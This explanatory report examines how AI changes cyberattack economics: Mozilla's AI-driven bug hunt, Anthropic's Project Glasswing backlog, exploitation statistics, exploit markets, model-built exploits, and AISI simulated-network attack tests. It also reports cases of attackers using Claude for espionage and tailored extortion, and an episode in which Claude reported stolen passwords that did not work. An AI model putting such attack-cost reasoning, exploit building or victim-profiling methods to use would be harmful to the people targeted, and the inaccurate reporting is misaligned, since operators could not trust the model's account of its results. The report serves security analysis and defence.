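Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423: the 271 from the announcement, 41 that outsiders reported and 111 others that its staff found by various methods, including the same AI search. More than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as highly serious, but an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox.

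This experience led Mozilla to the boldest recent conclusion against the maxim, that "the defects are finite" and defenders can now find them all. Mozilla accepts that attackers have had the advantage, which it attributes to experts finding flaws that machines missed. An attacker could spend months of expert effort on one flaw that no automated tool would have shown the defender. If machines can find everything that experts can, defenders can find those flaws with little effort too.

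Any fixed version of a program has a finite number of flaws, so Mozilla's argument depends on whether defenders can find them all. Its evidence is that the model found every category of flaw that people can find, and none that an elite researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla argues that because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they could reason about, future models shouldn't discover stranger kinds of flaw. That is plausible, but the model's results can't rule out flaws that it is unable to find. Mozilla also warns that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and flaws may increase as fast as the ability to find them.

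Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all the hidden bugs. In July, Mozilla (2026) published repairs for more high-impact flaws in Firefox 153, and in August it did the same for Firefox 154, where at least two of the reports came from OpenAI. These releases contain new code, so they don't refute the claim about the old flaws. But they show that outsiders could still find serious holes months after the most thorough search in the browser's history.

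One result more strongly supports repairs that block a whole class of flaws, so nobody has to find them one by one. Researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, which are templates that the browser's more privileged code relied on. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of fixing each case. In the logs of the AI search, Mozilla's staff saw the model try this route many times and fail.

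### More flaws than people can fix

Mozilla employs people to repair its browser. But much of the software that other products depend on has only a few volunteer maintainers, and the new searches have left them with a backlog.

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders early use of Mythos Preview. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic also searched over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Checking, reporting and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

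A message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026) recorded the project's public counts in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. In May, Anthropic could reasonably reply that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, but that no longer explains the backlog. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws on the May list, 967 flaws on that list would still have no known patch more than five months later.

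The queue behind these reports is much longer. By November, the AI models had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has yet checked. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%.

Not all of those are dangerous. Anthropic's count of confirmed flaws includes some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the AI's severity ratings with the maintainers'. Where both ratings were available, the AI had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. He also describes how five Mythos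 findings in curl, a data-transfer program maintained by Daniel Stenberg, turned out to be three false alarms, one harmless bug and one real vulnerability. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but his figures come from Anthropic's records. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, is more suspicious and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details.

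Even if the numbers were halved, thousands of flaws would remain unrepaired. But slow repair isn't inevitable. Anthropic reports that in the three weeks after it released a tool for companies to search their own code, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These customers owned the code and had staff to change it. Anthropic has said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed and the patches installed, and these figures are a good reason to do so.

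The searches have also turned up signs of more frequent rediscovery. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck describes another case, in which the company AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These cases are too few to give a new rediscovery rate, but they fit the expectation that people searching the same code with similar tools will find the same flaws. If that is right, it is becoming harder for an attacker to keep a flaw secret, but an attacker is also more likely to independently find a flaw that sits in a queue for five months.

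### What a patch gives away

The main objection to this reply is that publishing a repair also reveals the flaw. In open-source projects, an attacker can read the change. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, but it can't hide the difference between two versions of a program that everybody can download.

Attacks are most frequent soon after a flaw is disclosed. Rescorla cites research by Browne and colleagues in which the total number of exploitations grew roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that pattern, a tenth of the first year's attacks come in the first four days, and half in the first three months. Those data are more than 20 years old, and attackers have since become faster. For flaws first exploited after a patch was released, Mandiant estimated that the average time from the patch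 to the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023.

Patching is usually slower than that. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* tracked serious flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, now a favoured target for spies. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do it.

Suppose that half of the web server's remaining unpatched users install the patch every 32 days. When an exploit appears on the fifth day, about 17,900 of the 20,000 companies are still exposed. If automatic updates instead deliver the same patch to half of the remaining users every day, only 625 companies are exposed by then.

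VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* reports that about 29% of the flaws newly known to be exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published, up from about 24% the year before. Installing repairs faster could not have saved the first victims of those attacks, though it would have protected later ones. For the other 71%, defenders had at least some time to act. These percentages cover only flaws that attackers used, which are a small minority of all flaws, and do not measure how many companies lost anything.

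AI makes the delay more dangerous because, as Anthropic acknowledges, models like Mythos also cut the time and cost of exploiting a flaw. If a project publishes ten times as many patches, its users have ten times as much to install and attackers get ten times as many clues. Users of a browser that updates itself within days are probably still safer overall. But the owner of a router whose maker has gone out of business is worse off, as is a power station that can stop its controllers for maintenance only once a year.

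Such owners can't count on the shared repair. Anthropic advises them to rely on measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as a second check at login, safer default settings and logs good enough to reveal an intruder.

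## What attackers do with the flaws available to them

A power station that can't patch its controllers is in danger only if somebody attacks them, and attackers leave most published flaws alone. Their choice of flaws is a good test of the maxim. Attackers would use most of the flaws they know about if all were equally useful, but if cost decides, they would pick a few that work well and keep using them.

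### How few flaws they use

The largest count comes from the research behind the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free service that estimates the chance that attackers will use each published flaw in the next 30 days. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, gathered records of attacks from July 2016 to December 2022. Attackers had tried to exploit 12,243 of the 192,035 flaws on the public list, or 6.4%. They attacked the average flaw in this group on more than 500 separate days.

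"Exploited" here means that a network sensor or a decoy computer detected an attempt to use the flaw, even if the attempt failed. CISA uses a stricter test for its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It requires reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw or tried to, as well as a clear remedy. The catalogue had 866 entries when Jacobs and colleagues did their study.

More recent counts compare the flaws first reported as exploited in a given period with all the flaws published in that period. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, accepts evidence from many sources, 79 of which were each the first to report at least one exploited flaw in the first half of 2026. In Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), the security company's own analysts decide what counts as active exploitation.

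| Source | Period | Exploited flaws | Ratio to published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | July 2016 to December 2022 | 12,243 | 6.4% |
| CISA's catalogue | Up to the end of 2022 | 866 | 0.5% |
| Garrity | First half of 2026 | 495 | 1.4% |
| Flashpoint | First half of 2026 | 239 | 1.1% |

The ratios aren't strictly comparable, because the older counts had years to accumulate evidence. Still, every one of them is small. Nor is a shortage of exploits the whole explanation. Jacobs and colleagues found published exploit code for 24,133 flaws, so even if every flaw that attackers used had been one of these, they would have ignored about half of them. (Published code is often only a demonstration, and may need a good deal of work before it is useful to a criminal.)

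This evidence undermines the advice to close every hole, but it is consistent with the logical claim that one hole is enough, since an attacker who needs only one has no reason to use the other 99. Jacobs and colleagues cite a study of hundreds of companies in which the typical company repaired about 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. That rate falls far short of the maxim's standard, but it could be enough to deal with the few per cent that attackers use, if the company knew which ones they were. According to Jacobs and colleagues, a company that follows EPSS scores can protect itself against the critical flaws with an eighth of the effort needed when ranking flaws by severity.

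The low share of flaws that attackers use helps a company much less if it can't tell which ones they will use. Suppose its products contain 5% of Garrity's 495 flaws, or about 25. If it repairs 90% of all its flaws without regard to what attackers are doing, the chance that it has repaired all 25 is 0.9^25, or about 7%.

### Why attackers keep an old exploit

In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) offer an explanation for the low share. In their model, a mass attacker needs a lot of effort to build an exploit but very little to keep using it. The attacker therefore keeps using an old exploit until owners have patched so many machines that building a new one is worth the effort.

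The income from an exploit falls as owners update their machines. In the model, the number of machines that an exploit can still reach after time t is

N(t) = N × θ × e^(−λt)

where N is the number of machines, θ is the fraction that had the flaw at the start, and λ is the rate at which owners repair them. A second exploit is worth only what it adds. If it attacks the same version of the same program, it adds almost nothing, because the attacker can already get into those machines.

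A simplified example, with invented figures, shows where the delay comes from. An attacker's exploit for version 7 of a program earns $10,000 a month, and owners move half of the remaining machines to version 8 every six months. An exploit for version 8 would win back the machines that have moved, and the income from those would then halve every six months in turn. An income that starts at $10,000 a month and shrinks at that rate comes to about $86,600 in total. So after t months, the new exploit would earn

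$86,600 × (1 − 2^(−t/6))

If it costs $60,000 to build, the attacker would lose money by building it in the first ten months. If it costs $6,000, it pays for itself in less than three weeks.

Allodi and colleagues tested the model on records from the antivirus company Symantec that covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They could not observe the attackers' decisions, so they looked at pairs of successive attacks on similar computers and asked whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first. They sorted about 2.3 million observations of such pairs by the time between the attacks and the kind of software.

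In every kind of software, most pairs of attacks used the same flaw twice. A second attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. Even when the attacks came 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit. The model had predicted a delay of more than 100 days.

The model also predicts that attackers will rarely use two different flaws in the same version of a program. This was true of browser plug-ins and office software, but the results for servers were unclear, and Internet Explorer seemed to contradict it because of two flaws in version 7. The researchers compared the published exploits for these flaws and found that the second was essentially the first with the pieces rearranged and the variables renamed. Attackers had used the second flaw because doing so took almost no extra work. That fits the model well, but it also suggests that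 attackers will use more flaws when exploits take little work to write.

These are good reasons to think that effort limits mass attackers, though the statistics leave a lot unexplained. The effects were mostly in the predicted directions, but the model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits. They doubt this one, because several sellers compete in the underground markets. Symantec's software recognised attacks by their signatures, or characteristic patterns, so it was most likely to miss the newest exploits, and attackers may have switched to new exploits more often than it recorded.

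Allodi and colleagues conclude that once attackers have a mass exploit for a software version, they are fairly unlikely to attack its other flaws. The owner of a controller that can't be updated could therefore filter out that one attack at the edge of the network. This is sensible for one owner, but it would work less well if everybody did it, because the old exploit would stop earning money and a second one would become worth building.

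### Shopping for exploits

Most mass attackers buy or rent their exploits. Luca Allodi watched them do this in a Russian criminal market he calls RuMarket. At first he only had to register under a false identity to get in. In 2013 the Russian authorities arrested a prominent member, and the market expelled everyone who wasn't active, including Allodi. He and his colleagues spent more than six months building a reputation in related Russian forums before the administrators let them back in.

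*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) describes 38 packages containing 55 exploits. A customer could buy a single exploit for about $3,000 on average and $8,000 at most. Customers could also rent an exploit kit, a ready-made service that picks out vulnerable visitors to a web page, breaks into their computers and installs the customer's malware. Three weeks' rental averaged about $700. The kits were cheap partly because their exploits were old. Half of the exploits in kits reached the market more than nine months after the flaw became public, compared with about two and a half months for those sold singly.

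Sellers advertised each of the 55 exploits by the flaw's public reference number, so none was a zero-day. The customers made their money by attacking software that users had not yet patched. The median time between new exploits for the same maker's software was six months, and the longest gaps were about two years.

Allodi then compared the market with Symantec's records to see which exploits turned up in mass attacks. The odds of mass exploitation doubled when the number of replies to an advertisement doubled, and halved when the price doubled. So if an exploit that costs $1,000 has a 20% chance of mass use (odds of 1 to 4), a similar one at $2,000 has a chance of about 11% (1 to 8). A flaw's severity also helped to predict attacks, but only among flaws whose exploits were already for sale.

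This is a small sample from one market, and the link with price may not be causal, since buyers may reply most to advertisements for exploits they have heard work well. But the market does mean that attackers don't have to build everything themselves. One skilled person writes the exploit, and hundreds of unskilled people rent it for a few hundred dollars each. Attackers share exploits much as defenders share patches, which helps explain why so many attackers use the same few flaws.

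### How break-ins begin

All of these counts concern software flaws, but an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need one. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from roughly the year to October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if somebody unauthorised is confirmed to have obtained data. Leaving out accidents and misuse by insiders, the breaches began as follows:

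| First step | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% |
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | 16% |
| Using stolen or guessed credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting (winning someone's trust with an invented story, often by phone) | 6% |

The year before, flaws had started 20% of breaches and credentials 22%, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports. This is the first time in the report's 19-year history that flaws have ranked first. Credential abuse fell partly because Verizon has begun to count pretexting separately, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). The table also records only the first step of each breach. Passwork, which sells password software, points out that credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of the breaches.

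Fixing every software flaw would have stopped fewer than a third of these breaches at the first step. The maxim is closer to the truth if every password and every employee who answers the phone also counts as a hole, but then no defender can close every hole. A company with 5,000 employees can't prevent all their mistakes, but it can add layers of defense, such as a second check at login, so that one employee's mistake doesn't matter much.

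Herley's profit condition covers attackers who are after money, and Verizon's figures on motive show that it fits some industries better than others. Money was a motive in 98% of breaches in finance and 87% in manufacturing. Spying was a motive in 3% of breaches in finance, 15% in manufacturing and 21% in education. A bank can therefore think mainly about criminals' costs, while a university or a factory also has to allow for spies who would attack at a loss.

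### Are defenders gaining?

If the maxim described a permanent law, better defences would never change the balance for long. Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, propose a way to check. They list what people should expect to see if the advantage were moving towards defenders, under three headings:

- Threat: attackers have to give up easy methods, such as stolen passwords, for harder ones. Defenders catch them sooner, and criminals earn less.
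- Vulnerability: software has fewer serious flaws, and owners repair them before attackers can use the same ones year after year.
- Consequence: there are fewer incidents, smaller losses and fewer disasters that strike thousands of victims at once.

On the first two, Healey and Jain found more progress than they had expected. Intruders were caught much sooner than in 2011. The security company Veracode found that 52% of the applications it scanned in 2025 had none of the best-known kinds of web flaw, up from 32% in 2020. Among customers of Cobalt, which tests systems by attacking them, the median time to repair a serious flaw had fallen from 112 days in 2017 to 37.

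Even so, the consequences had got worse. Healey and Jain cite figures from the research firm Cyentia showing that companies reported 6.5 times as many incidents per quarter as in 2008 and that the median loss was about 15 times as high. Some of the increase probably comes from better detection and reporting, and some from businesses now doing almost everything on computers. Healey and Jain suggest that pressure from defenders also contributes, by driving the weaker criminals out of business and leaving "fewer but fiercer predators".

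The average also combines two opposite trends. Since 2008, companies with revenue above $1 billion have become a third less likely to suffer an incident in a given period, while small businesses have become twice as likely. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers have the advantage everywhere, because big companies have far more holes than small ones. Big companies also have far more money to spend on defence, and that spending seems to have reduced their risk.

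Later figures from Verizon, like the recent small rise in Mandiant's median dwell time, make the progress look less secure:

| Indicator | Expected if defenders are gaining | Latest yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that begin with a software flaw | Up, as easier methods fail | 20% to 31% |
| Breaches that involve a human element | Down | 60% to 62% |
| Flaws in CISA's catalogue that organisations fully repaired | Up | 38% to 26% |
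| Median time for a full repair | Down | 32 to 43 days |
| Median ransom paid | Down | $150,000 to $139,875 |

Only the first and last rows moved the right way, and the first is ambiguous. By Healey and Jain's reasoning, attackers break in through flaws more often because they can no longer just log in. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the change to slow patching, which would mean flaws have become the easy method. The repair figures favour this second reading. The median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to deal with than the year before, so it could have worked harder and still fallen behind.

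Healey and Jain admit that much of the data is poor, and rely on trends that appear in several independent sources. That is reasonable for the very large drop in dwell time since 2011, but it can't show what a change of a few points in one year means.

### What the counts leave out

These ratios include only attacks that someone detected. Most of the sensors behind the EPSS figures look for known patterns, so they are good at spotting an old exploit used across the whole Internet but likely to miss a new one used against a single ministry. Some of the lists also omit attacks that are easy to detect. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, runs vulnerable computers as bait, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws on them. Only 12 of those flaws were in CISA's catalogue. A stolen signing key, like the one Storm-0558 used, isn't a published flaw, so none of the ratios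 include it.

The share of flaws that attackers use is also a poor measure of harm, because it gives every flaw the same weight. In one study that Allodi cites, the most attacked 10% of flaws accounted for 90% of attacks. In another, of about 20 zero-days, two were used in millions of attacks, while most of the rest were used only a few dozen times. Counting attacks can mislead too, because a spy may need only a few dozen. For this reason, Allodi limits his conclusions to untargeted attacks. An attacker who targets a particular system chooses exploits that suit it, so a flaw's popularity among criminals doesn't reliably predict whether that attacker will use it.

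All the evidence of restraint by attackers comes from a time when exploits were expensive to build. In the model of the work-averse attacker, the maxim's all-powerful attacker is the case where that cost falls to zero. If AI makes exploits much cheaper, attackers should replace them sooner and use more of the flaws they now ignore.

By mid-2026 there was little sign of this in Garrity's figures. The number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months, but attackers had exploited only about 200 of the new ones within 31 days, about the same as in his counts for 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI, 14 (1.3%) were known to have been exploited. Garrity warns that it is too early to draw conclusions, because evidence of an attack often appears months or years after the flaw does.

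## How AI changes the costs of attack

AI could make most parts of an attack cheaper, from finding the flaw to working out how much each victim would pay. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, considered what this would mean for criminals who want money. (LLMs are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.) They put the value of an attack roughly as follows:

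value = profit per exploit × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

"Profit per exploit" means the attacker's net gain from each victim. Adapting an attack to each of a million victims used to take too much human work, so mass attackers targeted popular software and made money in ways that work on almost anyone, such as locking victims' files for ransom.

Some invented figures show how AI could change this. Suppose an attacker breaks into the computers of 1% of a program's users.

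| Program and attacker | Victims | Profit per victim | Cost of flaw and exploit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 users, human attacker | 100,000 | $5 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 10,000 users, human attacker | 100 | $5 | $10,000 | −$9,500 |
| 10,000 users, attacker with AI | 100 | $5 | $100 | $400 |
| The same, with extortion tailored to each victim | 100 | $50 | $100 | $4,900 |

The small program costs a twentieth as much to attack as the big one but has a thousandth of the users, so the human attacker ignores it. With AI, attacking it brings in $400, and the attacker can do the same to a thousand other obscure programs. Carlini and colleagues therefore predicted more attacks on little-used software, and extortion based on whatever the attacker finds on each victim's computer.

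They also expected the models' mistakes to matter little. If one attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. That is right if a failed attempt wastes only computing time, but it is too optimistic for an intruder whose failures set off alarms.

### Finding flaws

To test the first prediction, Carlini and colleagues took 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for flaws in their code. It flagged 54. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were vulnerable, three of them seriously. The search cost $270, or about $14 for each vulnerable extension and $90 for each serious case, plus the researchers' time. They thought this was still too expensive for criminals in 2025.

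Shared repairs don't help much with software like this. A $50,000 repair costs $100 per customer when a program has only 500 customers, compared with $2.50 in the web server example. Only one of the developers the researchers contacted about the flaws replied and fixed the extension.

Searching well-tested software costs more. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thousand searches of OpenBSD that cost just under $20,000 in total. One of them found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely. That search cost less than $50, but nobody could know in advance which of the thousand would find it. Treating $50 as the price of the flaw ignores the other searches, the same mistake as judging Herley's thief by the one theft that worked. The searches also produced several dozen other findings, so if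 there were 40 in all, the average cost was about $500.

It is less clear whether the newest models are much better than earlier ones at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations published 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI thinks the improvement in building exploits is much clearer.

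### Building exploits

The 2025 paper described language models as worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and its researchers couldn't get a model to build working exploits for the extensions. The 2026 models have made that description outdated.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the flaws it had already found in Firefox and asked it to build exploits for them. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 each. At that point, finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, as Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026. These exploits worked against Firefox's JavaScript engine by itself, so an attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox.

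Another test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run its own code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September, according to a second-hand account in Mathrubhumi.

Attacking known flaws is an easier test than finding new ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a harder set of tasks, in which the model attacks current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaw. Within this set, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%. OpenAI put Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber risk, which it defines as the ability to build zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only the goal.

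The costs are now low enough to change the work-averse attacker's decisions. In one of the 2026 examples, Mythos Preview took half a day and under $1,000 to turn a report of a known Linux flaw into an exploit that gave full control of the machine. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones by the next morning. In the earlier example of an attacker whose exploit was slowly losing victims, ten months passed before a new $60,000 exploit was worth building. At $1,000, it would pay for itself in about three days.

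But the cost hasn't fallen evenly. Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that make an exploit tedious to build from those that put a hard barrier in its way, such as randomized memory addresses. AI weakens the tedious kind most, because many copies of a model can work through the steps quickly and at the same time. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely. Even after several thousand searches, it couldn't turn any of them into a remote break-in, because of the kernel's layered defences. Later models may manage it. Companies that follow Gaynor's advice to raise the attacker's costs now have to work out which of their defences only make an attack tedious.

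### Choosing targets

In the earlier example, one person in 10,000 was a viable target (d), and Herley's targeted attacker needed one attempt in 20 to succeed (T). The attacker therefore needed a sign of viability that was T/d = 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else.

Suppose AI makes each attempt 100 times cheaper, while a successful attack still brings in the same amount. She can now afford to succeed only once in 2,000 attempts, so

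T/d = (1/2,000) / (1/10,000) = 5

A sign as informative as a mammogram, with its ratio of about 14.5, used to be useless to her and is now more than good enough. If each attempt used to cost $20, one success in 20 means that a victim brought in $400. In a population of a million people, 100 of them viable, her choices look like this:

| Whom she attacks | Viable targets attacked | Income | Cost at $20 each | Cost at 20 cents each |
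|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 100 | $40,000 | $20,000,000 | $200,000 |
| People with a sign as informative as a mammogram | 94 | $37,600 | about $1,300,000 | about $13,000 |
| People with a sign 500 times as common among viable targets | 50 | $20,000 | about $21,000 | about $210 |

At $20 an attempt, the attacker loses money whatever she does, though the best sign brings her close to breaking even. At 20 cents, she earns most by using the weaker sign, which lets her reach 94 of the 100 viable targets. She still can't afford to attack everybody. But many people who weren't worth attacking at $20 now are, even though their own security hasn't changed.

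The result depends on the whole attempt becoming cheaper. If $2 of the original $20 pays for human work that AI can't do, and the other $18 becomes 100 times cheaper, an attempt costs $2.18. T is then about 1 in 183 and T/d about 55, so the weaker sign is no longer good enough. A little remaining human work can therefore preserve much of the protection.

Cheap labour also weakens Herley's explanation of why scammers mention Nigeria. When each reply cost the scammer $50 in time, the ridiculous e-mail made $7,000 and the plausible one lost $30,000. If AI handles the correspondence for 50 cents per reply, the ridiculous e-mail makes $11,950 and the plausible one $19,500. Scammers should then switch to the plausible e-mail. Volunteers who try to waste scammers' time would mostly use up computer time instead, which costs very little.

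### Tailoring the attack and getting paid

The prediction about tailored extortion assumes a model can find what is valuable in somebody's files. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million e-mails sent or received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They compared language models with a standard tool companies use to find confidential data.

| | Standard tool | Language models |
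|---|---|---|
| Passwords found | about 300 | over 600 |
| Share of these that were correct | just under 70% | over 95% |
| Cost of searching all the e-mails | $1.50 | roughly $60 to $100 |

The researchers calculated that the extra cost was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents. People e-mailed passwords more often in Enron's day, so the numbers would differ for a modern company. The difference in accuracy is more informative, especially in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, the standard tool found only 21 passwords, while the language model's count changed by no more than 6%.

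The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's e-mails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. It correctly worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. Doing this for all 150 people would have cost several thousand dollars. If it cost $3,000, a blackmailer would have needed more than that from the one employee to make a profit. That makes it a poor business at 2025 prices, but a tenfold fall in price would lower the threshold to $300. GPT-4o mini was already more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, and it did better at finding the passwords.

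Criminals were soon trying something similar. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to study their financial records before deciding how much to demand. Some demands were above $500,000. The report is good evidence that tailored extortion is practical, although the demands don't show how much, if anything, the victims paid.

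Tailored messages don't yet pay for every kind of fraud. On Herley's figures, personal details would have earned the spammers he studied only about another 0.0028 cents per message. In the Enron test, just having a model read one e-mail cost between 0.012 and 0.02 cents, so reading one about each recipient would have cost at least four times what the tailoring earned. But a fraud that takes $500 from one recipient in 10,000 earns 5 cents per message, which makes the cost of reading trivial. AI should therefore change frauds of moderate value before it changes bulk spam.

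Tailoring also weakens the protection of making an unusual mistake. Florêncio and Herley thought a customer who used a dog's name as a banking password was safe because thieves had to try one method on everybody. A model can try the dog's name on one customer and the football team on the next. The thief still has to find the bank username, and the bank can still stop the transfer. None of these tests showed that AI makes it easier to keep stolen money, or to make an organisation with good backups pay a ransom.

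### Whole attacks in simulated networks

Cheaper parts of an attack don't help much if the attacker needs experts to put them together. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can assemble attacks by themselves in ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

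AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The Decoder describes more recent results in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed all 32 steps.

A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models that anyone can download and run. These are prices per run rather than per success, and a low price per run doesn't make an attack cheap if the model never finishes it. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

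The range is also much easier to attack than a real company's network. The AI model starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. In Lohn's model of attackers who learn, this is the case where the chance of detection is zero, and an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get through any number of layers of defense.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a much harder range, which simulates a company doing secret commercial research, with encrypted internal traffic, separate networks and protective software on its machines. AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

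| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

All 12 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate is very likely above about 78%. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what Zero Energy still leaves out: no person or AI responded to alerts, one of the Windows protections was turned off, and there were no cloud services or real employees. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and had mistakenly let them reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the next version of the range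 will test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's design. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a good security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

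The results are therefore strong evidence that AI has made the middle of an attack cheap, but they provide little evidence about how well it avoids detection. Hiding may matter less when an attack is fast. Mandiant's median intrusion went undiscovered for 14 days, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than one day. A model that tries hundreds of things in a few hours may be much noisier than a careful spy, but the noise protects a company only if somebody responds within hours.

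### What attackers have done with AI

The best-known case of state use is a spying campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group behind it, which it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check its results. Using Claude mainly saved the group skilled labour, and people still chose the targets.

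Ordinary attackers now have similar help. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September 2026, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use free programs that companies normally use to test their own security. These programs look for systems exposed to the Internet and try lists of weak passwords. Attackers have broken into some organisations this way and disrupted their work. Engadget attributes several days of trouble with online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to an AI-powered hack, but doesn't explain what the AI did.

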